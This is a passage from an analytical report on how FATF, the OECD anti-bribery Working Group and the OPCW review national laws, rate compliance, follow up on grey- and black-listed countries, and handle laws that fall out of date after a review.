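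Critics can cite FATF's own stocktake. Police forces often keep no record of informal help to colleagues abroad, so assessors have little evidence of it. The estimate that countries recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds comes from a limited sample, and 29 per cent of the countries outside FATF's membership fell short on the Recommendation that requires them to keep statistics. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the government under evaluation, which has an interest in the result.

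FATF responds that it limits how freely assessors can use their judgement. They should explain their reasoning and check the government's account against other credible sources, preferably several. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* (2022) argues that this structured approach ensures a level of consistency. In the stocktake, FATF also promised to collect better data and noted that most other standard-setting bodies assess only technical compliance.

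This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the charge of poor measurement, because careful reasons cannot supply a missing figure for laundered money. How much the poor measurement matters depends on how someone uses the ratings. The gap between 90 per cent and 9 per cent on laundering prosecutions would remain even if the measurements were quite inaccurate, but a one-step difference between two countries on one outcome might not, especially if different teams assessed them.

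## Who makes the judgement, and how consistent it is

Two teams of assessors could study the same country and choose different ratings, so it matters who makes the judgement and who can overrule it. The judge can be the state itself, a permanent secretariat, experts from other states, or the full body of members. The OPCW relies mainly on states and its secretariat, while the OECD Working Group and FATF use all four at different stages.

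### Four kinds of judge

A country's own officials know its law best and can find the court ruling or the clause in another statute that fills an apparent gap. Self-assessment also costs the international body very little. Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, mentions that filling in a questionnaire also brings government departments together and makes more of them aware that they should be prosecuting foreign bribery. But officials may want their country to look good, and honest ones also make mistakes, as the OPCW's corrections showed.

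A secretariat's staff, whom the organisation pays from its budget, read the laws of every member, so they are well placed to notice when two similar laws are about to get different grades. They know less about how a particular country's courts behave, and they work for the governments whose laws they read, which can make blunt criticism awkward. FATF sometimes has another organisation's staff run a whole evaluation. For example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led the evaluation of Austria that FATF (2026) adopted in February.

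Experts from other states are often working prosecutors, bank supervisors or ministry lawyers, who know from their work where laws tend to fail. Their governments bear much of the cost. In an OECD review, the examiners' governments pay for their travel, the country under review pays for answering the questionnaires and hosting the visit, and the OECD pays only for its own staff. FATF requires every member to supply a share of the experts, and any member that has not done so by the time the current round ends in June 2031 will have to pay for the missing labour. An expert may know only one legal system well, so FATF warns assessors against narrow comparisons with the rules in their own countries.

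The full body of members knows least about the country, since most delegates have only read the report. But its approval turns the opinion of a few experts into a finding by governments. It has little time to discuss each report. FATF, for example, normally discusses two or three reports at a plenary (a meeting of all its members) and spends three to four hours on each. Delegates also represent governments that trade with the country under review, need its help in investigations, and will later be reviewed themselves.

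### A disputed rating on its way through FATF

If FATF's assessors consider a country's law on company ownership partially compliant and the government thinks it should be rated largely compliant, the procedures for the current round give the government several chances to argue its case (FATF, 2024).

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 months before the visit | The government receives a first draft of the legal analysis |
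| 3 months before the visit | The government and outside reviewers receive a second draft, with preliminary ratings |
| The visit (usually 13 to 16 working days) | The team meets officials and private firms, then discusses its ratings |
| About 5 weeks after the visit | The government receives the first draft of the full report |
| About 13 weeks after the visit | The government and the reviewers receive the second draft |
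| At least 9 weeks before the plenary | The team and the government meet face to face |
| 6 weeks before the plenary | All members receive the report and can comment |
| 2 weeks before the plenary | Members receive a short list of key issues |
| The plenary | Members discuss the report and adopt it |

A FATF review team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. FATF's president appoints them, and the country under review has no say in the choice, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*.

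The secretariat carries over much of the legal analysis from the previous FATF assessment. Assessors re-examine a Recommendation mainly when the country's rules or FATF's standard have changed since then. If they disagree with an earlier conclusion about a law that has not changed, they must explain why. This approach keeps ratings stable, but it can also preserve an old mistake, so FATF tells assessors to look for significant errors in the previous report.

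Generally three outside reviewers then read the draft. They come from different countries than the assessors, and one comes from another assessing body, such as a regional group or the World Bank. They check whether the analysis supports the ratings and whether the ratings fit FATF's earlier decisions. A reviewer might point out that another country's similar ownership law got a better rating. The assessors have to respond, and the government sees the comment, but the reviewers cannot change the text.

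At the face-to-face meeting, the government can still persuade the assessors by producing a regulation they overlooked. If that fails, it can try to get the rating onto the list of key issues for the members to discuss in plenary. The list usually has five issues and never more than seven, while the report contains 51 ratings, so most ratings are unlikely to be debated. The plenary also concentrates on effectiveness, which makes it harder for a government to get time for a dispute about the wording of a statute.

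In the plenary, the government under review can speak but has no vote. The other members can overrule the assessors only by consensus. If twenty delegations want to raise a rating of "partially compliant" and one objects, the rating stands. This rule makes it hard for a country's allies to raise a low rating, but it also lets a single ally keep an overly generous one in place. The five or six assessors therefore hold most of the power to set ratings.

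Countries across FATF's global network then get a last chance to check the report for quality and consistency. FATF (2026) adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June and scheduled publication for September or October, after this check.

### Adoption in the OECD Working Group

The Working Group also does not give the reviewed country a veto, but its full membership does more of the detailed work. The two governments that lead an examination normally send two experts each. Where possible, one of those governments has a legal system similar to the reviewed country's, and one took part in that country's previous review. That similarity should help the examiners judge whether an unfamiliar clause is functionally equivalent to the treaty's.

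The OECD secretariat writes the draft with the examiners, and the country can offer corrections. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the secretariat about a recommendation, the draft must record the disagreement so that the full group can settle it. The group reads the draft up to three times. Between readings, the country and the examiners hold separate meetings to try to resolve disputes. The country can insist that the documents fully reflect its views.

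Because every member except the country under review has to agree, an ally of that country could in principle hold out for softer wording. But at FATF, an ally that wants a better rating than the assessors propose has to persuade everyone else.

The OECD and FATF can check a government's account against what companies and civil society groups tell them, if those groups can speak freely. The OECD lets officials of the country under review sit in on its meetings with these groups but tells them not to intervene. FATF's assessors can ask to meet private firms and other outsiders without any official present if they think officials would inhibit the discussion. FATF's rule is better because a bank is unlikely to criticise its supervisor while the supervisor is listening. Neither rule helps if the government decides whom the reviewers meet. The OECD's examiners can name the outsiders they want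 to see, but the government only has to make its best effort to bring them.

### What participants in the Working Group think

In 2015 Jongen emailed a survey to 192 people who had taken part in the Working Group, nearly all of its delegates and secretariat staff at the time. Of these, 74 replied, including 66 delegates. She also held 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020.

| Respondents who said that the Working Group, to a large extent or completely, ... | Share |
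|---|---|
| puts peer pressure on states | 76% |
| gives an accurate overview of a state's performance | 72% |
| leads states to learn from each other | Just under 70% |
| mobilises public pressure | 51% |

About 90 per cent of the delegates who answered the question felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations their country had received. Several said they were nervous before a review. Delegates sometimes spent longer negotiating the wording of a press release than the report's. This suggests that they cared about public criticism, even though only half of the respondents thought the group was good at producing it.

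Often only the delegates felt the pressure. Their colleagues in other ministries, who never had to face the group in Paris, felt less bound by its recommendations. One delegate said that a negative report had "hardly caused a stir" in the government. Jongen concluded that the reviews could support reform, but that their effect depended heavily on political will at home.

The survey measures the opinions of people who work in the system they were judging. More than 60 per cent of those invited did not reply. Jongen did not survey companies, journalists or campaigners, who might have been less satisfied with the accuracy of the reports. She does not claim that the reviews changed national policy. Still, more than a quarter of the respondents thought the reports were accurate only to a limited extent, even though they had little obvious reason to criticise their own work.

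Jongen also worked with Valentina Carraro and Thomas Conzelmann to compare five peer reviews. FASoS's *Open access article published in ‘Cooperation and Conflict’*, a notice from a Maastricht University research site, summarises the study. The three researchers used a survey and interviews with participants to find out how much pressure each review exerted and why this differed. Neither the subject under review nor the organisation in charge explained the differences, so governments may not feel much pressure from a peer review even when a respected organisation runs it.

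### Leniency between allies

One objection to peer review is that governments will be lenient with their allies, and there is some evidence that they try to be. Several of Jongen's interviewees said that delegates from countries with close economic, historical or political ties to the reviewed state sometimes tried to soften the recommendations it received. She also cites a study of the United Nations' human rights reviews by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, which found that strategic partners criticised each other less, but that the reviewed state took their criticism more seriously. Excluding allies would therefore remove some of the most persuasive critics as well as the most lenient.

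FATF has faced similar complaints. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014), a study of the 2003–2012 round of evaluations, reports that some assessors said "political" concerns had sometimes overridden their professional judgement when the plenaries of FATF and its regional bodies discussed ratings.

The consensus rules are the main safeguard. FATF also makes assessors disclose conflicts with their professional or private interests, but this may not cover a friendship between two governments. The consensus rules have not stopped the Working Group from publicly criticising important members, as its 2008 statements about Britain show. Neither Jongen nor Halliday and colleagues counted how often members weakened a finding before adopting a report. An outsider could do so by comparing the drafts with the published versions, but FATF keeps its drafts confidential.

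Open discussion between delegates may discourage leniency. Jongen cites research on the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews, which leave less room for such discussion. Their evaluations were less critical, and more of the members' comments were irrelevant.

### Powerful states and small islands

Some also suspect that FATF rates powerful states too leniently. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, tested this with the ratings of 106 countries and territories. He turned each set of ratings into a score, then ranked the jurisdictions separately on technical compliance and effectiveness, with 1 as the best rank.

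| Jurisdiction | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77th | 4th |
| New Zealand | 72nd | 6th |
| Australia | 81st | 13th |
| Canada | 83rd | 24th |
| Cayman Islands | 4th | 74th |
| Iceland | 10th | 78th |
| Vanuatu | 9th | 102nd |

The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand ranked almost 60 places lower on the quality of their laws than Littrell would have expected from their income and the size of their economies, so assessors were clearly not lenient with them on this measure. On effectiveness, these four countries did very well and small islands did badly.

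Littrell then ran regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant, on the 61 jurisdictions with a white or black majority. Having a black majority was associated with a difference of about 8 places in technical compliance rank, small enough to be due to chance. It was associated with an effectiveness rank 22 places worse, even after he controlled for income, economic size, small-island status and technical rank. Being a small island was associated with a further 20 places. He concluded that there was persuasive evidence of bias in the effectiveness ratings, but not in the technical ones.

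Littrell's figures cannot separate bias from real differences in performance, which nobody has measured independently. The United States, for example, may be better than Vanuatu at catching launderers. Littrell also added the categories for small islands and the four English-speaking countries after noticing that they stood out, which makes their effects look more certain than they are. He concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of "data torture" for using so many variables on so few cases. He works at the central bank of the Bahamas, itself a small island state, but wrote in a personal capacity.

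Re-ratings probably explain part of the pattern too, because they update only the technical grades. An island that received a bad report and quickly fixed its laws would appear to have excellent laws but poor results. Littrell's findings are a good reason to investigate the effectiveness ratings, but they do not show that assessors were unfair.

The order of evaluations can also favour large states. By April 2021, seven years into the previous round, FATF had not published a report on nine of its own members, including France, Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, while 78 non-members had one. For the current round, FATF decides the order mainly by how long ago each member's last report appeared, ideally with no more than 11 years between reports. It also considers the size of each member's economy.

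### Differences between assessors

Halliday and colleagues found serious problems with the assessors in the earlier round. A large proportion worked on only one country, so they had no other evaluation of their own to compare it with. Several people told the researchers that quality varied considerably between the evaluating bodies, although the gap narrowed over time. Officials of the country under review also chose many of the private firms and other outsiders whom the assessors met.

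The researchers use banks' reports of suspicious transactions as an example of how an inexact comparison can affect a rating. Some countries tell banks to report a transaction at the slightest suspicion, while others expect them to investigate first and report only the serious cases. The number of reports per country is therefore a poor measure of how vigilant the banks are. Officials in some countries complained that assessors had not dealt with this properly, and the researchers found no careful analysis showing that the figures were comparable.

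Their evidence comes from close study of four IMF evaluations, visits to Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius, and interviews at the IMF and FATF. This is enough to identify weaknesses but not to show how common they were. The round they studied ended in 2012. FATF now requires assessors to complete a training course, tries to put at least one experienced person on each team, and has the outside reviewers check for inconsistencies. It adopted the first two reports of the current round only in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), so there has been little time to see whether these measures work.

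A direct test of consistency would be to have two teams assess the same country separately, then compare their ratings. None of these studies did that. Duplicating a whole evaluation would be expensive, but duplicating the legal part would cost fairly little, because assessors do most of that work from documents before they travel. FATF could give the same statutes to two groups of trained assessors and see how often they disagreed.

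### The burden on small states

A FATF evaluation takes up to 18 months. The government has to explain its legal changes criterion by criterion, supply evidence on all 11 outcomes, and respond to a series of drafts, often within three or four weeks. A large country can give each subject to a different office, but in a small one the same few officials may have to do all of it while also running the system the assessors are examining.

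FATF and the OECD both try to limit the work. FATF allows a shorter visit to a small or simple jurisdiction, and assessors take a "light touch" with criteria on which nothing has changed. The OECD coordinates with other organisations so that a country does not face several visits or questionnaires at once. These measures reduce repetition, but a FATF evaluation has the same number of outcomes, drafts and deadlines for Vanuatu as for the United States.

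There is little evidence on how much the burden costs. Halliday and colleagues found in 2014 that no international organisation had made a substantial effort to measure the costs or benefits of money-laundering controls. Jongen's interviewees, many of them from wealthy countries, described repeat reviews as a drain on staff in several ministries, and one called a repeat "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". The threat of a repeat review had pushed some governments to make at least small improvements. It presumably puts more pressure on a country with fewer officials, whether or not its law is worse.

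## What happens to a country with a poor rating

A government that gets a bad review may do nothing. The OECD Working Group can then review the country again and criticise it in public, and the OPCW can send another note. FATF can put the country on a public list that banks around the world consult, but it does this in stages, and many countries with poor ratings never reach the list.

### Regular and enhanced follow-up

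When FATF adopts an evaluation, it also adopts a roadmap of "key recommended actions", the changes the country most needs to make. If the country is a member, FATF's president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister. Jongen found that OECD delegates often felt the pressure of a review while their colleagues at home did not. Writing to a minister is a sensible way to put pressure on officials at home too.

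FATF expects its members to complete or nearly complete these actions within three years, and to raise any rating of partially compliant or non-compliant by then. It checks more closely when the evaluation was worse.

A country with good results goes into regular follow-up. It writes its own progress reports, and nobody checks what it writes about effectiveness unless it acknowledges that important work remains. Experts from other countries review only the Recommendations that FATF has since revised or on which the country wants a better rating. FATF publishes the experts' legal analysis but not the country's account of its own progress.

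In enhanced follow-up, the experts check every action on the roadmap. If a member has still not done enough after three years, FATF sends a high-level mission to meet its ministers. FATF can then publicly declare that the member does not sufficiently comply with the standards, and can consider suspending or ending the country's membership.

### When FATF refers a country for direct review

FATF refers the countries with the worst results to its International Co-operation Review Group, which monitors them directly and can propose listing them publicly. The group covers both FATF members and non-members.

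The table gives the thresholds in FATF's October 2024 procedures. All the numbers are minimums, and a country needs to meet only one condition in a column.

| Ratings | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the review group |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Six key Recommendations | 1 partially compliant | 3 partially compliant or non-compliant |
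| The 11 outcomes | 6 moderate, or 1 low | 9 moderate or low, of which 2 are low; or 6 low |

Under the six key Recommendations, countries should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets, and require financial firms to check their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Most of the rest of the system depends on these rules, so three weak ratings on them count as much as 15 on any of the Recommendations.

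FATF has amended its procedures since then, including in June 2026, according to FATF (2022), so anyone applying the thresholds to a new evaluation should check the current edition. The instructions for choosing the ratings are in a separate manual for assessors.

The review group can also review a country that has not had a bad evaluation. Any delegation with direct knowledge of serious problems in a country can nominate it, and the group also reviews countries that do not participate in FATF or a regional body or that withhold their evaluation reports. Otherwise, a government could stay off the list by withholding its results.

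### Similar laws on different rungs

Austria and Latvia have the same legal score, but the thresholds apply to them differently. Eight of Austria's 11 outcomes are rated moderate or low. Either at least one is low or all eight are moderate, and both cases lead to enhanced follow-up. Latvia has only one outcome rated moderate or low, so it belongs in regular follow-up unless that outcome is low.

Weak results can easily take a country further than that. The average country in FATF's 2022 stocktake had about nine weak outcomes, so it would have met today's test for referral if two of them were low. FATF could hardly monitor all such countries directly, so it selects them by their weight in the financial system. It gives priority to a country that meets any one of these conditions:

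- it is a FATF member
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks
- its broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy, exceeds 10 billion US dollars.

The other referred countries go into a pool. Their regional bodies check their progress, as in enhanced follow-up, and the review group looks at the pool again as new data arrive. The group can move any country from the pool to direct review at any time.

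Suppose two middle-income countries outside FATF copy the same model law. Assessors find the same gaps in both and give each 16 weak technical ratings, so both qualify for referral. The larger country, with 30 billion dollars of broad money, faces direct review and, if it is too slow to fix the gaps, a public listing. The smaller one, with 3 billion, goes into the pool, and most foreign banks will never hear about its gaps.

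This makes sense if the aim is to protect the world's financial system, since less dirty money can pass through a small banking sector. But it makes the list a poor guide to the quality of national laws, because a country may be left off only for having a small banking sector.

The thresholds also give governments a reason to fix easy problems before dangerous ones. Each government had 16 weak ratings and could have escaped the test of 15 by improving any two before the assessors' visit. It would naturally have picked the two that were easiest to fix. The separate test for the six key Recommendations limits this tactic, because a government can't make up for a missing money laundering offence by improving its statistics.

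### The observation year

A country under direct review first gets an observation period, generally 12 months, to work through its roadmap. FATF does not list the country during this time. A panel of reviewers for the country's region then examines what it has done. If the country has completed or nearly completed the actions, FATF ends the review without listing it.

If important work remains, the panel draws up a new roadmap with a deadline for each action, and FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the members adopt the roadmap, FATF adds the country to its public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list.

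FATF's members meet in February, June and October. If they adopted a member country's evaluation in October 2026, the country's observation year would end in October 2027, and FATF could list the country in February 2028 at the earliest. Countries outside FATF may have a little longer, because their observation period starts only when FATF adopts their roadmap.

Listed countries normally report at every second meeting, or at every meeting if they have missed most of their deadlines. About a year after the government made its commitment, the review group considers whether the country has made enough progress. If it has not, FATF can call on its members to have their banks apply extra checks to business with the country, and later to take countermeasures. The list of countries subject to these calls is commonly known as the black list.

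If a government refuses to commit to the roadmap, FATF can go straight to calling for extra checks. Whether a country goes on the grey or black list therefore depends on how its government responds to FATF as well as on how bad its laws are.

A country on the list can find it hard to leave if the reviewers disagree. If the regional panel unanimously proposes to remove it, the other members can reject the proposal only by consensus. But if the panel is split, removal needs a consensus among the members, so one opponent can keep the country on the list. FATF also needs a consensus to issue a public statement, so in principle one ally of the country can block a call for tougher measures.

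### The lists after October 2026

The grey list had 22 entries in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which cites a US Treasury notice. That leaves 18 entries, since no additions were announced.

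| List | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
| Black list, extra checks | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |

Four of the 18 joined the grey list in 2026. FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February and Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor.

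FATF publishes a statement on each listed country, but the statement can be out of date because countries with no immediate deadline may put off reporting. FATF (2026) noted in June that Kuwait and Papua New Guinea had put off reporting, so it repeated its earlier statements about them.

Vietnam may be close to facing stronger measures. In October, FATF expressed significant concern about its pace of progress and said it would consider next steps unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by the next meeting.

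As countermeasures against North Korea, FATF tells other countries to end their banks' dealings with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches on their territory, and limit business with North Korean people and companies. For Iran, it gives the example of stopping financial firms from opening branches there or Iranian firms from opening branches abroad.

### How Monaco left the grey list

FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Monaco has few inhabitants, but it is rich, and the size filter does not exempt wealthy countries with more than two banks.

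Two years later, FATF found that Monaco had substantially completed its action plan. The finding was preliminary because FATF still had to visit the country (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). As of 11 September, the visit had not yet taken place (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*).

Such a visit normally takes two days. A team of at least five people, all of whom have followed the country's case, meets officials, private firms and a minister. The team has to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the country is keeping them up, and judge whether the government is committed to continuing. It then writes a report for the review group's next meeting.

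FATF took Monaco off its grey list on 30 October 2026 (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Monaco had been on the list for 28 months, the last four after FATF had found its action plan substantially complete. According to FATF, Algeria and Namibia had the same kind of visit as Monaco before they left the list in June.

Leaving the grey list does not change a country's ratings. A government that wants better technical ratings has to request a re-rating from the body that evaluated it. At the next full evaluation, assessors examine whatever the roadmap did not cover. A country can therefore leave the list while several of its laws are still weak, as long as it has dealt with the actions FATF considered most urgent.

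### What banks must do about a listed country

FATF asks its members to consider a country's grey-listing when they assess risks. It does not tell banks to treat every customer from that country as suspicious. The legal effect of a listing depends on each country's own rules.

British rules used to require extra checks on customers in "high-risk third countries". Since 30 June 2026 the automatic requirement has covered only customers and transactions linked to countries on FATF's black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). A bank in London no longer has to make extra checks on a company just because it is Kenyan. The bank still has to make them if it assesses the risk as high, and it may take the company's location into account.

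The US Treasury told financial institutions to consider FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their own policies. American and British banks therefore have a good deal of discretion over how they treat grey-listed countries. Much of the pressure probably comes from this discretion. A bank can ask a customer for more documents, delay a payment or decline the business, which gives firms in the listed country a reason to complain to their own government.

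FATF cannot control how heavy the penalty is. Two countries with the same listing may fare quite differently if one depends on foreign banks and the other hardly uses them.

### Repeat reviews at the OECD, reminders at the OPCW

The OECD Working Group can put pressure on a government by repeating a review, as it did with Britain, and by criticising the country in public. But a government can put up with the embarrassment and paperwork for a long time if nobody outside a few ministries notices. Britain took more than eleven years after ratification to pass the comprehensive statute that the reviewers wanted.

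The OPCW relies on reminders and help instead of penalties, and its members have been slow to complete their laws. A grey list for chemical weapons laws would not necessarily work better. Being listed can make the law a higher priority for a minister, but the country may still lack a lawyer with the technical knowledge to draft it. The threat of listing might do more where ministries are arguing over a finished draft, or where a government never answers the yearly note and the OPCW's offers of help therefore have little effect.

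FATF is now also more lenient with the poorest countries. If a country on the United Nations' list of least developed countries comes under direct review, its observation period is normally two years. The review group can also leave such a country in the pool if members agree it poses no significant risk, even when its broad money exceeds 10 billion dollars.

### Hurried laws

Deadlines encourage governments to pass laws quickly, and FATF's deadlines are strict. A new law normally counts only if it is in force when the country submits its progress report. FATF makes an exception if parliament has already passed the law, its text will not change, and it will take effect before the members meet.

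A country on FATF's observation list may have to change several statutes in 12 months, then issue regulations and train the people who will apply them. A year is not long for this work, since Georgia took 19 months just to amend its criminal code, even with the OPCW's help.

A country can save time by copying another country's law, and this is often reasonable because banks' duties need not differ much from place to place. But a copied law can fail if the institutions it relies on are missing or weak. For example, a law requiring banks to report to a financial intelligence unit does little if the unit has two employees and no computer system. FATF's technical grade should reflect a missing institution but may not reflect a weak one, because assessors judge how well institutions work in a separate grade for effectiveness.

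FATF has complained about rushed, "tick box" legislation, but the laws governments would have passed more slowly might not have been better. The OPCW's record of abandoned drafts suggests that, for some countries, the realistic alternative was no law at all. Still, a government working to FATF's timetable has little time to consult the banks and officials who will have to use the law.

### Charities, migrants and small customers

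Banks can reduce their risk by dropping a whole category of customers. A charity that sends money to a listed country may earn a bank very little income but require a lot of checking, so closing the account is cheaper than finding out whether the charity is honest. Migrants who send money to their families can lose services for the same reason.

In its October 2026 statement, as FIN-FSA summarised it, FATF tells its members that banks should not cut off entire classes of customers, and asks countries not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. It gives a similar warning about Myanmar, even though it asks for extra checks there. This matters in practice because the current grey list includes Haiti, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen, where aid agencies need to pay staff and suppliers.

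The February and June statements contained the same warnings. FATF has no direct power over a bank that ignores them, and banks still have a reason to be too cautious. A bank may face a fine and bad publicity for letting a terrorist payment through, but usually faces neither for turning away an honest charity.

FATF has tried to reduce the harm by listing fewer poor countries. It revised the listing process to focus on countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system and to support those with little capacity. The size filter and the longer observation period for the least developed countries are meant to do this. The narrower British rule should also help, since banks no longer have to run extra checks automatically on customers in grey-listed countries. But these changes do little for a charity working in a country that remains on the list.

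### Better law, or law that looks better?

Governments do change their laws under FATF's system, as Botswana did after its 2017 evaluation. But the timing alone can't show how much of the change was due to pressure. FATF concentrates on countries when their ratings are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. It is equally hard to tell whether a listing causes money to leave a country, because the corruption or weak banks that led to the listing could also have driven investors away.

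A fairer comparison would be between countries with slightly more than 10 billion dollars in broad money and countries with slightly less, among those that were outside FATF, were not high-income and met the test for referral. The two groups should be fairly similar, but only countries above the line face an almost automatic direct review. If those countries improved their laws faster over the next few years, the pressure of review would be a likely cause. The result would be rough because few countries are close to the line at any one time.

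Spending years on FATF's list does not guarantee that a country will reform. Iran agreed an action plan with FATF in 2016 and has still not dealt with most of it. It has ratified two United Nations conventions that FATF wanted it to join, on organised crime and on terrorist financing, but with reservations that FATF considers too broad. FATF also wants Iran to remove exceptions from its terrorist financing offence. In September 2026 Iran reported a new framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets, which FATF called limited progress.

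FATF read the reservations attached to Iran's ratifications and kept the countermeasures in place, although a simple checklist would have counted the ratifications as two completed measures. Its reviewers can therefore refuse credit for a cosmetic change when the weakness is in the text. The case also suggests that pressure works poorly on a government that is already cut off from much of the financial system and has less to lose from staying on the list.

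Weaknesses in how a country applies its laws are harder to detect. The roadmap includes actions on effectiveness, so a listed country normally has to show that it has the laws and uses them. Reviewers check this again in a two-day visit before removal. They can ask whether prosecutors have begun bringing new kinds of cases, but the visit is too short to learn whether prosecutors will keep doing so once the country is off the list.

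The pressure probably improves the text of many laws, especially where the government depends on foreign banks and has the staff to respond. There is much less reason to be confident that governments apply these laws. Removal from the grey list is better evidence of this than a higher technical grade, because reviewers visit the country and ask questions before removing it, but removal covers only the actions on that country's roadmap.

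## Amendments and backsliding after a law has passed review

FATF's grade for a country's laws can be out of date on the day FATF adopts it. Assessors count the laws in force at the end of their visit, but compare them with the Recommendations as they stood about 15 months before FATF's members discuss the report. For a report due in October 2027, they would use the standards as they stood on 1 July 2026.

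After a law passes review, the reviewers' finding can become outdated in three ways. The international standard may change while the national law stays the same. A parliament, government or court may weaken the law. Or officials may stop enforcing the law even though it remains unchanged.

### New chemicals on the treaty's list

In November 2019, OPCW members approved changes to Schedule 1, the strictest of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The additions included the nerve agents known as Novichoks. The Director-General notified members on 10 December, and the changes took effect for all of them 180 days later, on 7 June 2020.

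National laws followed much more slowly. According to the OPCW, 82 of its 193 members had the changes in effect in their national law by 31 July 2025. Another 12 were working on amendments, and 99 had not acted or had not reported.

| Region | In effect | In process | Not done or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 1 | 38 |
| Asia | 19 | 5 | 32 |
| Eastern Europe | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17 | 0 | 16 |
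| Western European and other states | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 82 | 12 | 99 |

The figure of 99 is not a count of countries with outdated laws, because it includes the 27 countries with no reported implementing law, which had nothing to amend. Some of the others may have updated their laws without telling the Secretariat, since only 22 countries sent it any news on the subject in the year to July 2025.

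A "complete" grade is weak evidence that a law is current. All 23 Eastern European members have laws that cover every initial measure, but the Secretariat could confirm coverage of the new chemicals in only 12. Worldwide, 130 countries have complete laws. Even if all 82 countries with confirmed updates were among them, 48 complete laws would have no confirmed update.

An outdated list of chemicals does the most harm in a country that bans only the listed chemicals, because new agents such as Novichoks stay legal there. If the law instead defines chemical weapons by purpose, making a Novichok to kill someone is still a crime, but a laboratory might not need a licence to produce the chemical, and a trader might not have to report a shipment.

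### Four ways to refer to a list

After the 2019 decisions, the Secretariat looked at how national laws refer to the Convention's lists and found at least four methods. Each method usually leaves updates to a different body.

| Where national law puts the list | Who normally has to act when the treaty's list changes |
|---|---|
| In an annex to the statute | Parliament, unless the statute lets a minister amend the annex |
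| In an annex to regulations or administrative directives | The minister or agency that issued them |
| In a national control list of chemicals or of goods with both civil and military uses | The body that maintains the control list |
| Nowhere: the law refers directly to the treaty's list | Possibly nobody |

Only a direct reference can update automatically, and only if the law means the treaty's list as it stands at any given time. A law that refers to the schedules "as amended from time to time" would have covered the new chemicals from 7 June 2020. If it refers to the schedules as they stood when parliament passed it, the country has to amend the law to cover them. Many references don't specify which version applies, which leaves the question to the courts. The OPCW's count of 82 combines countries that amended their laws with countries whose laws needed no amendment, so it doesn't show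 how well automatic updating works.

There is a constitutional objection to national laws that automatically adopt changes to a treaty's list. Suppose a country imprisons anyone who makes a Schedule 1 chemical without a licence. When an international conference adds a chemical to the schedule, it widens a national crime without a vote in the country's parliament. A court might refuse to convict someone over the new chemical if only parliament can create crimes in that country. A defendant could also argue that they lacked fair warning if the government had never published the new list at home or in the national language.

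One answer to this objection is that parliament did vote when it chose to refer to a list it knew could change, and it can repeal the reference at any time. This is more convincing for a technical list of chemicals than for a clause that lets foreign governments redefine the offence. Where the objection might still succeed, parliament could put the list in regulations and require a minister to update it within, say, 90 days. The government would then adopt and publish each change itself, without waiting for parliamentary time. The minister could still miss the deadline, but a reviewer could easily detect that.

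### Re-rating and revised standards

FATF revises its Recommendations periodically, and it has a firmer system than the OPCW for checking whether countries have kept up. Most countries submit a follow-up report about three years after their evaluation. In that report, experts assess the country against every standard that FATF has revised since the cut-off date, even where the country previously had one of the top two ratings. Malaysia, which has satisfactory ratings on all 40 Recommendations, could therefore lose one even if its law stays the same.

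When FATF members settle a disputed reading of an existing standard, assessors apply it in all later reports, but the decision does not automatically reopen old ratings. Two countries with the same law can therefore have different ratings if one was evaluated before the decision and the other after it.

A country that wants Recommendations re-rated names them seven months before the relevant meeting if it is in regular follow-up, or nine months before if it is in enhanced follow-up. FATF won't consider the request unless the country's framework, the standard or the standard's interpretation has changed, so a government cannot use a re-rating to reargue a dispute it lost in the original evaluation.

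A country that asks for a re-rating takes some risk, because the experts examine every criterion of the Recommendation, including the parts of the law that have not changed, and may point out weaknesses that the first team missed. This makes the re-rating more reliable than a check of the new clause alone, because an amendment can fix one problem and create another elsewhere in the statute.

### When a country weakens its own law

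Under its October 2024 procedures, FATF can also act when a country's compliance drops, for example because the legislature repeals or replaces an important part of the law, or because a court takes powers away from investigators or makes part of the system unenforceable. If the law falls to partially compliant or worse on one of the six key Recommendations, the members can require a new report that re-rates it. For the other 34, they can ask the country to fix the problem as part of its follow-up. The government can give the members its explanation before they decide.

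Serious backtracking is also a ground for nominating a country for direct review, without the usual observation period.

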